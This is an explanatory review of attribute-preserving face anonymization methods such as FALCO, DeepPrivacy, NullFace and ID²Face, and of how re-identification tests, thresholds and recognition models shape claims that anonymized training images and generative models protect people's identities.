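# Does Attribute-Preserving Anonymization of Training Images Prevent Re-identification by Generative Models?

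## What face replacement is meant to achieve

Attribute-preserving anonymization alters images of people to remove their identity while keeping chosen traits (the retained attributes), such as age, expression and pose. Its main technique is face replacement, in which software finds the face in a photograph and replaces it with a generated face that belongs to nobody. Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026), in *Face De-Identification*, a survey of 112 methods, trace the wider effort to hide faces from recognition software back to 1996, five years after the first successful demonstration of automatic face recognition. The goal they set is that neither a recognition program nor a human observer should be able to tell who the person is, while the image should still serve the applications that need it.

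Much of the interest in face replacement comes from machine learning, where developers want to train models on photographs of people who never agreed to it. Whether those people can still be identified after their faces are replaced may depend on whether someone has the altered images, analyses them with a large model, or only prompts an image generator trained on them.

### Why curators hide faces, and why blurring was not enough

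Training collections are often too large for anyone to ask everyone pictured for permission. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson et al., 2025) examines DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images that its curators gathered from web pages archived between 2014 and 2022. The people in these images may not know that someone uploaded them. A picture passes from a website into a web archive, then into a table of links, and then into the dataset that a developer downloads to train a model. CommonPool's predecessor, LAION-5B, was used to train image generators including Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. CommonPool's curators ran a face detector over the images, and the download script blurs every detected face unless the user turns blurring off. Hong and colleagues estimate that the detector misses at least 100 million images of real faces. Face replacement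 has the same weakness when it relies on automatic detection.

Privacy law is another reason to anonymize images. According to *Face anonymization preserving facial expressions and photometric realism* (Celona, Bianco and Schettini, 2026), privacy statutes in the European Union, California and Japan require either anonymized data or explicit consent, and obtaining consent at scale is "rarely feasible". *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?* (Hukkelås and Lindseth, 2023) describes the same obstacle for research on self-driving cars, whose cameras film whoever is in the street. Whether hiding a face is enough to make an image legally anonymous is a separate question.

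The older ways of hiding a face share one recipe. Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Blur*, express each of them with a mask M, a grid that holds 1 for every pixel inside the face region and 0 everywhere else. If X is the original image and Y the material that covers the face, the released image is

X′ = X ⊙ (1 − M) + Y ⊙ M,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. For blurring, the industry standard, Y is a smoothed copy of the same image, in which each pixel is a weighted average of its neighbours. For pixelization it is a grid of blocks, each in its average colour, and for masking it is plain black. Medicine has its own variant, the black bar over the eyes, which *How much of a face is a face* describes as a long-standing clinical practice. Many face replacement systems follow the same recipe with a generated face as Y. The pixels outside the mask stay as they were.

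For many purposes, the crude methods reduce a model's performance only slightly. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021) tested object-recognition models trained on ordinary photographs to see how well they handled pictures with hidden faces. Accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.5 percent on average, depending on the method. For *HABIT* (2026), a dataset for teaching robots to work alongside people, researchers retrained a robot-control model on face-blurred recordings of six tasks, and its success on each task changed by at most one trial in twenty. The robot relied on people's posture and arm movements and on the layout of the workspace, which all remain visible when faces are blurred.

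Anonymizing faces has a larger effect when the task involves the face. Hukkelås and Lindseth trained models on pictures with blurred, masked or replaced faces and tested them on unaltered pictures. When the task was to outline people and other objects in the street scenes of the Cityscapes dataset, the treatment of faces made no significant difference. The score was 36.7 out of 100 with original faces, 36.4 with blurred ones and 36.6 with replaced ones. When the task was to locate body joints and facial points in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the score fell from 65.2 to 53.5 with blurring and to 52.0 with masking. With replacement it fell only to 60.6, about seven points above the score with blurring. COCO also had more faces to anonymize. A detector found them on 95,295 of its 149,813 people, against 4,456 of 17,919 in Cityscapes.

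When an image's label depends on the face itself, blurring the face removes almost everything a model could learn from the image. *Chehre* (2026) is a collection of 2,400 videos of facial expressions that human annotators had to judge, so it shows the performers' facial movements on 42 synthetic people, matched to the performers in gender and apparent age where possible. *Face Anonymization Made Simple* (2024) describes the same difficulty for doctors, who must hide a patient's identity in a case study without losing the facial signs of illness. *Now You See Me, Now You Don't* (Egin, Tangherloni and Dantcheva, 2026) gives the example of researchers who want to study emotions in recorded therapy sessions. *Face De-identification* (2024), an earlier survey, reports a proposal to use deepfakes in medical research because older methods removed details that matter for diagnosis.

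A clinic, for example, might want to train a model to notice patients in distress. One of its photographs might show a patient of about sixty in a waiting room, wearing a jacket, with a strained expression and the head turned to one side. The clinic would replace the face with a synthetic one and keep the age, expression, pose, jacket and room. Real projects collect similar material. *Harnessing the Power of Technology to Transform Delirium Severity Measurement*, the protocol for an intensive-care study, calls for cameras to record the patient's face, limbs and room around the clock, normally for at least 72 hours, so that software can detect expression and head pose. *How Can Research on Artificial Empathy Be Enhanced by Applying Deepfakes?* applied emotion recognition to consultation videos of 327 patients.

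### How software recognizes and generates faces

Face recognition software does not compare photographs pixel by pixel. A recognition model converts each face into a face embedding, which is a list of numbers, and its training pushes the lists for two photos of one person close together and the lists for different people apart. ArcFace, the recognition model most common in research on hiding faces, produces 512 numbers per face. To compare two embeddings a and b, software usually computes their cosine similarity:

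cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The formula treats each list as an arrow and scores the angle between the two, giving 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Two ordinary photos of the waiting-room patient should score high, and an ordinary photo paired with one in which the face has been replaced should score low. Whoever runs the software chooses the threshold above which two faces count as one person.

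To identify an unknown face, the software also needs a gallery of named reference photos. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) describes how the program extracts features from the search photo, compares them with those of the gallery photos and returns a list of candidates ranked by score. With good portrait photos and a gallery of 12 million people, the best programs of 2018 failed to rank the right person first in just over 0.1 percent of searches. A search cannot find someone who is missing from the gallery, although a program set to return a fixed number of candidates will still return the closest matches.

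Replacement faces come from two kinds of generator. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks trained against each other. One turns random numbers into images, and the other learns to distinguish those images from real photographs. After training, the first network can produce a realistic new face from any new set of random numbers. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. It makes a new image by starting with noise and removing it in small steps, typically 20 to 70 in the system that Egin and colleagues built. Stable Diffusion is also a diffusion model, so the same technology can be used to anonymize a collection of images and then to learn from it.

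A vision-language model takes an image, usually with a written question, and replies in text. It learns to connect clothing, objects and places with words by training on enormous numbers of images paired with text, like those in CommonPool. It uses the whole picture and needs no gallery.

### Matching, inference and extraction

Re-identification means linking an anonymized image, or a model's output, back to the person in the original image. The term covers operations that differ greatly in what an attacker needs to carry them out.

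In matching, the attacker has the anonymized image and a gallery of named faces. Software computes the embedding of the replaced face and looks for the gallery face with the closest embedding. If this search matches the waiting-room photo to the patient's profile picture on a social network, the replacement has not achieved its most basic purpose.

Inference draws on the whole image and can work without the face. Mahloujifar and colleagues give the example of a soccer player whose face has been cropped out but whose uniform and number still reveal the name; they exclude this kind of identification from their study. Hukkelås and Lindseth list gait, clothes, ears and body shape among the cues that can identify a person, and Wei and colleagues treat hiding the face as one part of hiding the person. In *Attribute-preserving Face Dataset Anonymization via Latent Code Optimization*, Barattin, Tzelepis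 and colleagues call unchanged clothes and backgrounds "a glaring privacy vulnerability". In the waiting-room photo, a neighbour might recognize the jacket, or a vision-language model might help identify the clinic.

An attacker can try to extract training images from a trained model without ever having seen them. Extraction is possible because of memorization, the model's retention of particular training examples. *GenEAva* (2025) singles out identity memorization, in which generated faces replicate real people from the training data. *Privacy in Image Datasets* (2026) warns that a generator that reproduces private pictures exposes them to anyone who can use it. Without recovering a picture, an attacker may also use membership inference to determine whether a particular record was in the training data, or identity inference to determine whether any image of a particular person was.

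Suppose someone asks a generator trained on the clinic's anonymized photos for an image of a patient in a waiting room, and receives a near copy of the training picture. The copy would show the synthetic face with the real jacket and the real room. Identifying the patient would still require matching or inference.

### The case for anonymity

Companies that sell face replacement state the conclusion most boldly. brighter AI's *Protect every identity in public*, a leaflet from a German vendor, calls the company's synthetic overlays "exempt from data privacy regulations". Gil Perry, cofounder of the Israeli company D-ID, makes a similar claim in MIT Technology Review's *This startup claims its deepfakes will protect your privacy*: a shop that turns filmed customers into avatars with the same attributes can "eliminate the need for consent". The full conclusion, that both the images and any model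 trained on them are anonymous, rests on four premises:

1. Replacement removes what identifies the face.
2. What the image keeps does not identify the person.
3. A model trained on the images reveals no more about a person than the images do.
4. Low re-identification rates show that premises 1 and 2 hold.

A re-identification rate is the share of anonymized images that a given recognition test still matches to the right person.

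The argument for premise 1 is that the new face is not derived from the original. Barattin and colleagues use a generator that outputs random, non-existing faces, and conclude that "no information about the original identities is retained". But to keep pose, colour and background, their method also copies parts of an encoding of the real photo into the new one, so the claim holds only if those parts contain nothing of the identity. Hukkelås and Lindseth's DeepPrivacy2 uses a generator that never receives the pixels under the mask, and they rate its protection as similar to that of masking the face out. They are more cautious about systems that transform the original face instead of painting over it. Such systems often keep expressions better but offer no formal guarantee that the identity is gone.

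Premise 2 is easiest to accept when the retained attributes are coarse. Egin and colleagues estimate age, gender, race and emotion from the original face and describe these as features that "do not reveal identity". They then put them into a text prompt for the generator, such as one describing a middle-aged Asian woman with a neutral expression. Millions of people fit that description. brighter AI advertises a much closer likeness, down to the position of the eyelids, and fewer people match as more details are kept. Premise 2 also covers the jacket and the waiting room.

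Premise 3 tends to go unstated. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) comes near it by listing DeepPrivacy, an early face replacement system, among the answers to models that leak their training data. There is a good argument for it in information theory, the data processing inequality. Write X for the original photo, X′ for the anonymized one and W for the trained model. If developers compute W from X′ and from nothing else that bears on X, then

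I(X; W) ≤ I(X; X′),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Training cannot add facts about the patient that the anonymized photo lacked. The condition is a real restriction, though. Developers often start from a model that has already learned from photos on the web, and those may include other pictures of the same patient.

Premise 4 concerns measurement. According to Celona and colleagues, the field's main privacy measure is the drop in accuracy when recognition software processes anonymized faces. brighter AI's *Company Presentation* illustrates the reasoning with one pair of pictures. Analysis software assigns both faces the same gender, age (23) and neutral emotion, but gives them a match of only 16 percent and classes them as different people. The company concludes that its anonymized faces "cannot be matched" by facial recognition.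 This kind of test compares only faces. It can support premise 1, and premise 2 as far as facial traits go, but its score does not depend on the patient's jacket or on which clinic the room is in.

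## How a synthetic face keeps attributes and changes identity

A face replacement system needs the original photo to give the new face the waiting-room patient's strained expression and turned head. Premise 1 therefore depends on what information the system takes from the photo and whether any of it identifies the patient.

FALCO, a 2023 method by Barattin and colleagues, was to their knowledge the first to hide identities in a dataset while explicitly keeping the facial attributes. The labels of the original photos should still fit the new photos, so that developers can train on the new ones. Several later papers use FALCO as a baseline.

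### FALCO step by step

FALCO needs no newly trained network because it generates faces with StyleGAN2, a GAN already trained on a collection of face photographs called FFHQ. StyleGAN2 builds each picture from a latent code of 18 layers, each with 512 numbers. The first layers act when the picture is only 4 by 4 pixels, and the last ones add detail at 1,024 by 1,024. *StyleGAN2 Distillation for Feed-forward Image Manipulation* (2020) sorts the layers into coarse, middle and fine.

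This arrangement allows mixing two faces by taking some layers from one code and the rest from another. In *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), the paper on StyleGAN2's predecessor, coarse layers contribute the pose, general hair style, face shape and eyeglasses. Middle layers contribute smaller facial features and whether the eyes are open, and fine layers mainly contribute the colour scheme.

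Applied to the clinic's photos, FALCO would work as follows:

1. An encoder called e4e inverts the patient's photo, which means that it finds a latent code from which StyleGAN2 approximately reproduces the photo.
2. StyleGAN2 generates a pool of random faces, larger than the clinic's collection, and FALCO keeps the code of each one.
3. Another network, FaRL, describes the patient's photo and every generated face with 512 numbers each. FaRL learned from 20 million face images paired with text. FALCO picks the generated face whose numbers are closest to the patient's.
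4. FALCO assembles a new code. Layers 0 to 2 and 8 to 17 come from the patient's inverted photo, and layers 3 to 7 start out with the values of the generated face.
5. An optimization procedure adjusts layers 3 to 7, and nothing else, until the resulting face differs from the patient's in identity but resembles it in attributes.

The last step changes 5 × 512 = 2,560 numbers per photo. It relies on two losses, which are scores that measure how far a result is from a goal. The identity loss is

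L_id = | cos(E_A(x_A), E_A(x_R)) − m |,

where x_R is the real photo, x_A the anonymized one and E_A the recognition model ArcFace. The margin m is the cosine similarity that the optimization aims for. With m = 0, the loss is smallest when the two face embeddings are at right angles, roughly as they would be for two strangers. Because of the absolute value, a similarity of −0.5 is penalized as heavily as one of +0.5. The target is an unrelated face, not the most dissimilar face possible. With m = 1 the loss would ask for the same person again.

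The attribute loss is

L_att = ‖ E_F(x_A) − E_F(x_R) ‖₁,

where E_F stands for FaRL. It compares the two descriptions number by number and adds up the absolute differences. Here Barattin and colleagues use a more detailed description than in the pairing step. FaRL divides each image into 14 by 14 patches and produces 512 numbers for every patch, about 100,000 in total, which preserved attributes better in their trials. According to their supplement, the procedure runs for 50 rounds of about three seconds each on one graphics card, or two and a half minutes per photo.

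### What FALCO takes from the original

Thirteen of the 18 layers, or 6,656 of 9,216 numbers, come directly from the inverted photo of the patient. Barattin and colleagues claim that nothing of the original identities remains. This is true of the random faces in step 2, but the finished face combines these 13 layers with five others that FALCO has tuned against the patient's photo.

The claim is part of a comparison with CIAGAN, an older system that gives the new face features of a real person from its training data. FALCO does not use another real person's face, but this does not show that it removes the patient's own.

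Whether a synthetic face keeps attributes and changes identity depends on what the copied layers carry. Barattin and colleagues say that the layers FALCO copies carry pose, colour and background, and they assign identity to layers 3 to 7. The 2018 StyleGAN paper only partly supports this division, because it says the coarse layers carry the shape of the face as well as the pose. StyleGAN2 has two layers for each of nine resolutions, so its coarse layers are 0 to 3, and FALCO copies three of these four. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangle Before Anonymize*, object that FALCO never explicitly separates identity from other attributes, so the results may retain some of the original identity.

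The identity loss offers some protection against this because ArcFace compares the whole synthetic face with the patient's. If the copied layers made the two faces look alike, the optimization would adjust the other five layers to compensate, but it can only correct for similarities that ArcFace detects.

FALCO preserves backgrounds less well than one would expect from the layers it copies. *Face Anonymization Made Simple* considers this a defect and attributes it to FALCO's losses, which do not cover the background. It also finds that FALCO often changes gaze direction, because FaRL's features do not encode gaze. Barattin and colleagues consider the lost background good for privacy. They also acknowledge that inversion can be inaccurate, and that FALCO may lose a hat or another attribute that is rare in the generator's training data. In the clinic's images, the jacket and room would become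 less recognizable, although the clinic meant to keep both.

### How useful the images remain

To measure how useful anonymized images remained for training, Barattin and colleagues anonymized the training portion of CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity portraits, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "smiling" and "wearing hat". They trained a classifier on the anonymized portraits with the original labels and tested it on real ones. Its accuracy was 0.818, compared with 0.854 for a classifier trained on the originals. Most of the loss came from the 23 labels for the inner face, where accuracy fell from 0.841 to 0.782.

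The average overstates how well the method would work for the clinic. Some attributes are so rare that a classifier can score well by always predicting that the attribute is absent. Baldness scored 0.977 with this method and with two competing ones. Smiling, one of the few labels that describe an expression, scored 0.667. Raising the margin m from 0 to 0.9, which lets the new face look more like the old one, brought the overall accuracy to 0.83 and made re-identification slightly more frequent.

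### Painting a new face into the old picture

Older systems erase the face and generate a new one in the gap, a technique called inpainting. *DeepPrivacy* (Hukkelås, Mester and Lindseth, 2019) conditions its generator on the background and the pose, which means the generator receives them as extra input that its output must follow. The pose consists of seven landmarks, which mark the ears, eyes, nose and shoulders. Hukkelås and colleagues call these inputs "privacy-safe information" and claim total anonymization, since the generator never receives the face it replaces.

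This is a stronger argument for premise 1 than FALCO's. It doesn't support premise 2, because the clinic's photo would still show the real jacket and room. *DeepPrivacy2* (2022) makes a similar criticism of systems that anonymize only the face.

Maximov, Elezi and Leal-Taixé (2020) observe in *CIAGAN* that generators given the original face tend to leak some of it into the new one, often enough for a human to recognize the person. So they give their generator a drawing of landmarks instead. Of the usual 68 landmarks, they keep only the outline of the face, the mouth and the bridge of the nose. The mouth preserves a smile and the nose gives the pose, while the generator can vary the shape and spacing of the eyes. It also receives the surrounding picture, including the forehead, from which it learns to match the skin colour.

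CIAGAN also controls who the new face resembles. In early trials, a generator given only the landmarks soon began to reproduce faces from its training data. Maximov and colleagues therefore also give it a randomly chosen label for one person in the training set, and another network steers the generator towards that person's features. The new identity is meant to match neither the original person nor the labelled one. Barattin and colleagues doubt that this solves the privacy problem, because the new face still draws on a real person's features.

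Barattin and colleagues ran both systems through their CelebA-HQ test:

| Training images | Inner face | Outer face | All 40 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 0.841 | 0.868 | 0.854 |
| FALCO | 0.782 | 0.852 | 0.818 |
| DeepPrivacy | 0.766 | 0.851 | 0.814 |
| CIAGAN | 0.728 | 0.837 | 0.785 |

FALCO leads DeepPrivacy by less than half a percentage point overall. Its lead is much larger for a few attributes, such as the absence of a beard (0.762 against 0.557), but DeepPrivacy does better on eyeglasses and make-up. Because seven landmarks capture little of an expression, Celona and colleagues retrained DeepPrivacy with all 68, so that the new face follows the original expression more closely.

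### Steering a diffusion model away from the person

The diffusion methods of 2025 go back to using the whole photo. Kung, Varanka and colleagues (2025), in *NullFace*, argue that erasing a face also erases its gaze and expression, which landmarks restore unreliably. They use inversion instead, which for a diffusion model means working out which noise would have led it to a given photo. For every step t, NullFace records

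z_t = (x_{t−1} − μ_t(x_t, c)) / σ_t,

where x_t is the noisy image at that step, μ_t the model's prediction of the next, cleaner image under a condition c, and σ_t the strength of the noise. In other words, z_t is the part of the photo that the model failed to predict. If the model runs again with the same condition and the recorded noise, it reproduces the photo, face included.

To get a different face, NullFace changes the condition. It computes the ArcFace embedding of the patient's face, reverses the sign of every number and feeds the result to Stable Diffusion through an add-on that accepts embeddings. A scaling factor sets how far the new face departs from the old one. At each step the model makes one prediction with the reversed embedding, c_id, and one with an empty embedding, ∅. NullFace combines them:

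ε̂ = λ · ε(x_t, c_id) + (1 − λ) · ε(x_t, ∅).

In its comparisons with other methods, λ is 10, so the formula takes the neutral prediction and adds ten times the difference that the reversed embedding makes. The neutral prediction is meant to preserve gaze and expression, and the added difference is meant to change the identity.

Steering also starts late. With a setting of 70 in a 100-step run, the first 70 steps follow the recorded photo and only the last 30 apply the reversed embedding. Kung and colleagues show that steering from the beginning changes even the person's posture, while starting very late nearly reproduces the original. A user can also mask parts of the face to exempt them from steering. In one example, the pimples on a patient's cheeks remain visible while the rest of the face changes.

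Kung and colleagues replaced the recorded noise with inpainting, using a version of Stable Diffusion that paints over the face, and kept the identity condition the same. On CelebA-HQ, the error in head pose more than doubled, from 0.058 to 0.127, and the error in expression rose from 11.6 to 18.1. Re-identification fell slightly, from rates already below 1 percent. Using the original face therefore made the images considerably more useful, with only a small increase in measured re-identification.

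Kung, Varanka and Sebe (2025), in *Reverse Personalization*, reach a similar result with a different method. People commonly use a scale like λ to make a generated portrait look more like a particular person. Kung and colleagues noticed that high values exaggerate the person's features, as a caricature does, and reasoned that negative values should weaken them. Their method feeds in the patient's real embedding and sets the scale to −10, so the model subtracts ten times the difference the embedding makes. A written prompt such as "an elderly man" can set the age, sex and race of the new face. The method still reuses noise recorded from the original photo, which keeps the pose, the surroundings and much of the expression.

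Kung and colleagues compared how well different methods preserve age, sex and race on CelebA-HQ:

| Method | Age error (years) | Same sex | Same race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse Personalization, with text control | 3.7 | 99.5% | 87.0% |
| Reverse Personalization, without | 4.9 | 92.7% | 60.9% |
| DeepPrivacy2, with text control | 3.9 | 98.1% | 82.4% |
| DeepPrivacy2, without | 4.8 | 87.5% | 64.0% |
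| FALCO | 5.0 | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| NullFace | 5.5 | 87.1% | 62.8% |

Without text control, every method in the table changed the apparent race in about a third of the photos or more. The method from *Face Anonymization Made Simple* preserved gaze and pose about as well as NullFace but kept the person's apparent sex in only 30 percent of cases. Systems described as "attribute-preserving" can therefore preserve different attributes, and a clinic would have to check that a system preserves the ones its own model needs.

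### Training a model to separate identity

In *Beyond Inference Intervention*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue against steering a model after training because it has never learned to treat identity and attributes as separate, so changing one also changes the other. Results from *Reverse Personalization* support this argument. As Kung and colleagues made the scale more negative, re-identification became rarer, but expression, gaze and pose also moved further from the original.

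ID²Face, the alternative that Yang and colleagues propose, learns to separate identity from other attributes during training. It uses two photos of the same person. ArcFace extracts the identity from the first photo. The system takes everything else from the second, after corrupting the face region so that little of the identity remains. It adds landmarks from the uncorrupted face to preserve expression and geometry. The model then has to reconstruct the second photo from these inputs. Since the corrupted image no longer clearly shows who the person is, the model must get that from the identity input.

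At the time of use, ID²Face replaces the identity input with a random one. It encodes the patient's identity as a vector v, draws a random vector r and removes from r whatever points in the direction of v:

u = r − (⟨r, v⟩ / ‖v‖²) · v.

The result, u, is at right angles to v. The system decodes u into the identity of the new face. Hair, background, expression and pose still come from the patient's photo.

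Yang and colleagues write that this makes the new identity "fully decorrelated" from the original, which is more than the formula guarantees. A vector at right angles to v still depends on v, and someone who collected enough such vectors for one patient could calculate the direction of v, up to its sign. The released photos do not contain these vectors, so this is a gap in the guarantee, not a demonstrated attack. The decoder may also distort angles, so two vectors at right angles may not produce embeddings at right angles.

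Their ablation study removed one component at a time and showed that identity easily leaks through the attribute channel. When the face region was not corrupted, recognition software ranked the right person first for 41 percent of the anonymized images, compared with almost none for the full system. Without the paired photos, the figure was 22 percent. Pose was slightly more accurate in both cases, but expression improved only when the face region was left uncorrupted, and the pixels that supplied the expression also supplied the identity.

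### Where identity and attributes overlap

All these designs assume that the traits worth keeping differ from those that identify a person. Yang and colleagues state this assumption formally in their supplement. They split a face image x into an identity part, P_s x, and a utility part, P_u x, which contains such things as pose, expression and background. They assume that the two parts are independent, and that a person's identity label c depends only on the identity part. For the anonymized image x̂, the rules of information theory give

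I(x̂; c) = I(P_u x̂; c) + I(P_s x̂; c | P_u x̂).

The left side is the information that the anonymized image reveals about who the person was. The last term is the share from the new identity, which a well-chosen random face can bring close to zero. The term before it is the share from the retained attributes. Yang and colleagues assume this term is zero. If they are wrong, no choice of new face can remove that share, because the system deliberately keeps those attributes.

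The assumption is most plausible for traits that change from one photo to the next. Knowing who the patient is, for example, would not tell anyone which way she was facing in a photo. The assumption is much less plausible for traits that stay with a person and differ between people. Age is a mild example. Anyone who knows the patient knows she is about sixty, so her age is not independent of her identity, although millions of other people are the same age.

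Recognition models mix traits such as age and race into their embeddings. Kung and colleagues tested a variant of Reverse Personalization built on InstantID, a generator designed to reproduce a given person. Re-identification fell, but the apparent age was off by 16 years on average, and the apparent race stayed the same in only 20 percent of cases. They explain that InstantID's identity embedding carries other facial attributes too, so moving away from the person's identity also changed the apparent age and race.

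Skin tone raises the same difficulty. CIAGAN matches it to the real forehead, and Celona and colleagues restore it after generating the new face. They separate an image into shading, which comes from the light, and albedo, the colour of the surface itself. They combine the new face's albedo with the original's shading to avoid bringing back identity cues from the original's albedo. But they then shift the new face's colours until their average and spread match the original's, which restores skin tone, one of the main things that albedo records. The original's shading also depends on the shape of the face as well as the light, since the shape of the nose, for example, affects the shadow beside it.

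Face shape is more specific to a person, and most of these methods keep some of it. FALCO copies most of the coarse layers, CIAGAN traces the outline of the face, and ID²Face and the system of Celona and colleagues use detailed landmarks. Maximov and colleagues say that landmarks contain little identity information, but they also describe the generated face as "a composition of both the landmark identity and the desired identity". A method can also score higher on the standard test of usefulness by making the new face look more like the old one, because CelebA-HQ's 40 labels include "oval face", "big nose", "pointy nose", "narrow eyes" and "bushy eyebrows".

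Salar, Liu and Zhao (2025), in *Controllable Localized Face Anonymization via Diffusion Inpainting*, measured how keeping real facial features affects re-identification. Their system can keep chosen parts of the real face, such as the eyes for an ophthalmologist. On portraits of men from CelebA-HQ, the re-identification rate was 0.5 percent when they replaced the whole face. It rose to 2 percent when they kept the real lips, 4 percent with the eyes, 9 percent with the eyebrows, 10 percent with the nose, and 24 percent with the eyes, nose and lips together.

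A scar can be both the attribute to preserve and the mark that identifies a person. Kung and colleagues recommend NullFace's masks for a doctor who wants to publish photos of a burn patient after reconstructive surgery, with the treated cheek visible and the rest of the face changed. The cheek is the reason for publishing the photo, but it may also be the part of the face that the patient's acquaintances know best, and no mask can hide it from them while showing it to the doctor's colleagues.

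## What re-identification rates measure

A re-identification rate depends on the recognition model, the reference photos, the threshold for a match and the people in the pictures, and changing any of these can change the rate considerably. A low rate in one test is therefore not proof that a face no longer identifies anyone, contrary to Premise 4.

### How a test counts matches

Barattin and colleagues count an image as re-identified if software still detects the person's identity. This definition doesn't specify what counts as detecting an identity, which researchers usually determine with one of two scores.

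When the attacker searches a gallery, rank-1 accuracy is the share of anonymized images for which the right person comes first in the list of candidates. Guessing at random from a gallery of N people gives a rank-1 accuracy of 1/N, so a score of 5 percent is no better than chance with 20 people but 500 times chance with 10,000.

The other score, the true accept rate, applies to pairs of photos. The software accepts two photos as one person if their cosine similarity s exceeds a threshold τ:

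FAR(τ) = P(s > τ | different people)

TAR(τ) = P(s > τ | same person)

The tester sets τ so that the false accept rate (FAR) has a fixed value, such as 0.1 percent. The true accept rate (TAR) is then the share of anonymized photos that the software still matches to a real photo of the same person. A perfect anonymizer would make every patient look like a stranger, so its TAR would also be 0.1 percent.

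A false accept rate of 0.1 percent sounds strict, but it applies to each comparison, and a search makes one comparison for every person in the gallery. Suppose the clinic's anonymizer leaves a true accept rate of 1 percent at this setting, and the patient is in the gallery:

| People in the gallery | Expected false matches per search | Chance of at least one | Share of all matches that are right |
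|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | 2% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | nearly 100% | 0.001% |

An attacker who knows which 20 people had appointments that day would seldom get a match, but about a third of the matches would be right, compared with 5 percent of random guesses. Against the same anonymizer, with the same score, an attacker with a million names would get about a thousand wrong matches in every search.

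### FALCO's scores beside those of random faces

Barattin and colleagues tested FALCO with two versions of FaceNet, a recognition model from 2015. One had learned from a face collection called CASIA-WebFace and the other from VGGFace2. For comparison, they also scored faces that StyleGAN2 had generated at random. These are the re-identification rates on CelebA-HQ:

| Images | CASIA version | VGGFace2 version |
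|---|---|---|
| Random faces | 3.61% | 1.08% |
| DeepPrivacy | 3.61% | 1.05% |
| CIAGAN | 2.19% | 0.37% |
| FALCO, identity loss only | 3.28% | 0.58% |
| FALCO, identity and attribute losses | 3.06% | 2.06% |
| FALCO, complete (m = 0) | 2.80% | 1.67% |
| FALCO, complete (m = 0.9) | 3.41% | 1.76% |

The random faces are not based on the people in CelebA-HQ, so any match between them is a coincidence. With the CASIA version, such coincidences produce a re-identification rate of 3.61 percent, which is higher than FALCO's 2.80 percent. The measure therefore provides no evidence that FALCO leaks identity, but it probably would not detect a small leak either.

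FALCO does less well with the VGGFace2 version, where its re-identification rate is 1.67 percent, about 1.5 times the rate for random faces. With this version, adding the attribute loss raised the rate from 0.58 to 2.06 percent, as one would expect if the retained attributes carried some of the identity. With the CASIA version, the same change lowered the rate slightly, so the conclusion about whether preserving attributes increases re-identification depends on which version is used.

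The strangest result is in the last row, where m = 0.9 and FALCO aims for a similarity of 0.9, meaning almost the same person. A sensitive test should match a large share of these images, but the rate rose by only 0.61 percentage points with one version of FaceNet and 0.09 with the other, and the CASIA result was still below that of random faces.

One explanation is that the optimization, which can adjust only five layers, did not reach its target in 50 rounds. If the finished faces never came near a similarity of 0.9, a low rate is the correct result, and m gives much less control than the formula suggests. The other explanation is that the faces did become more similar but mostly stayed below the threshold for a match, so the rate hardly changed. The average ArcFace similarity at each setting would help distinguish between the two.

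Later measurements suggest that both are partly true. Celona and colleagues ran nine anonymizers on CelebA-HQ and reported average similarities instead of match rates, again with two versions of FaceNet. FALCO's faces had average similarities of 0.48 and 0.50 to the originals, the highest of the nine, while DeepPrivacy's had 0.19 and 0.22. The two systems' match rates in the table above differ by less than one percentage point. The comparison is not entirely fair to FALCO, which sets its target in ArcFace's embedding, not FaceNet's. Celona and colleagues also compared each face with its own source photo, which has the same pose. Even so, 0.48 is much higher than the similarity between unrelated faces, which FALCO aims for at m = 0, and the match rates barely reflected this.

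### Borrowed thresholds

The number of matches that a similarity of 0.48 produces depends on the threshold. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) set FaceNet to a false accept rate of 1 percent and got a threshold of 0.467 for cropped faces. If that threshold applied to the images of Celona and colleagues, roughly half of FALCO's faces would count as matches. This estimate is rough because the two teams may have used different versions of FaceNet, but it is far higher than 2 or 3 percent.

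Parlayıcı and colleagues studied cloaking, which changes a photo slightly so that recognition software fails while people still recognize the face. They reviewed the evaluations of 13 methods published between 2021 and 2026 and found that ten used the same four thresholds. The earliest copy they could date is from 2021, and none of the papers that copied them explains where the numbers came from. The thresholds are supposed to give a false accept rate of 1 percent. They gave 0.8 to 2.0 percent on aligned and cropped faces, but 2.3 to 5.4 percent on whole photographs, because whole photographs of different people resemble each other in background and framing.

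A threshold error can also make an anonymizer look worse than it is, if the threshold is too low. Parlayıcı and colleagues also show why rates near 0 or 100 percent are hard to interpret. They scored the same cloaked photos as whole images and as aligned crops, at several cloaking strengths. Across those strengths, the gap between the two success rates varied by a factor of 8.2, while the gap in similarity varied by a factor of only 1.34. Near either end of the scale, a rate barely changes however much the faces are altered. FALCO's rates of 2.80 and 3.41 percent are in that range.

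### Different recognizers, different results

*Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models* (2025) tested three anonymizers with three recognition models on LFW, a collection of face photos from the web. These are the true accept rates at a false accept rate of 0.1 percent:

| Images | FaceNet | ArcFace | AdaFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photos | 90.96% | 99.06% | 99.62% |
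| RiDDLE | 0.314% | 0.628% | 0.384% |
| G²Face | 0.105% | 0.628% | 1.082% |
| iFADIT | 1.152% | 1.711% | 1.187% |

G²Face is the safest of the three when measured with FaceNet. Its true accept rate equals the false accept rate, which is the best any anonymizer could do. Measured with AdaFace, however, G²Face leaves about eleven times as many matches as chance would produce, and RiDDLE is safer. The absolute numbers are small: all the percentages fit a test of roughly 2,860 pairs, and if that was the test's size, FaceNet matched three of G²Face's images and AdaFace matched 31.

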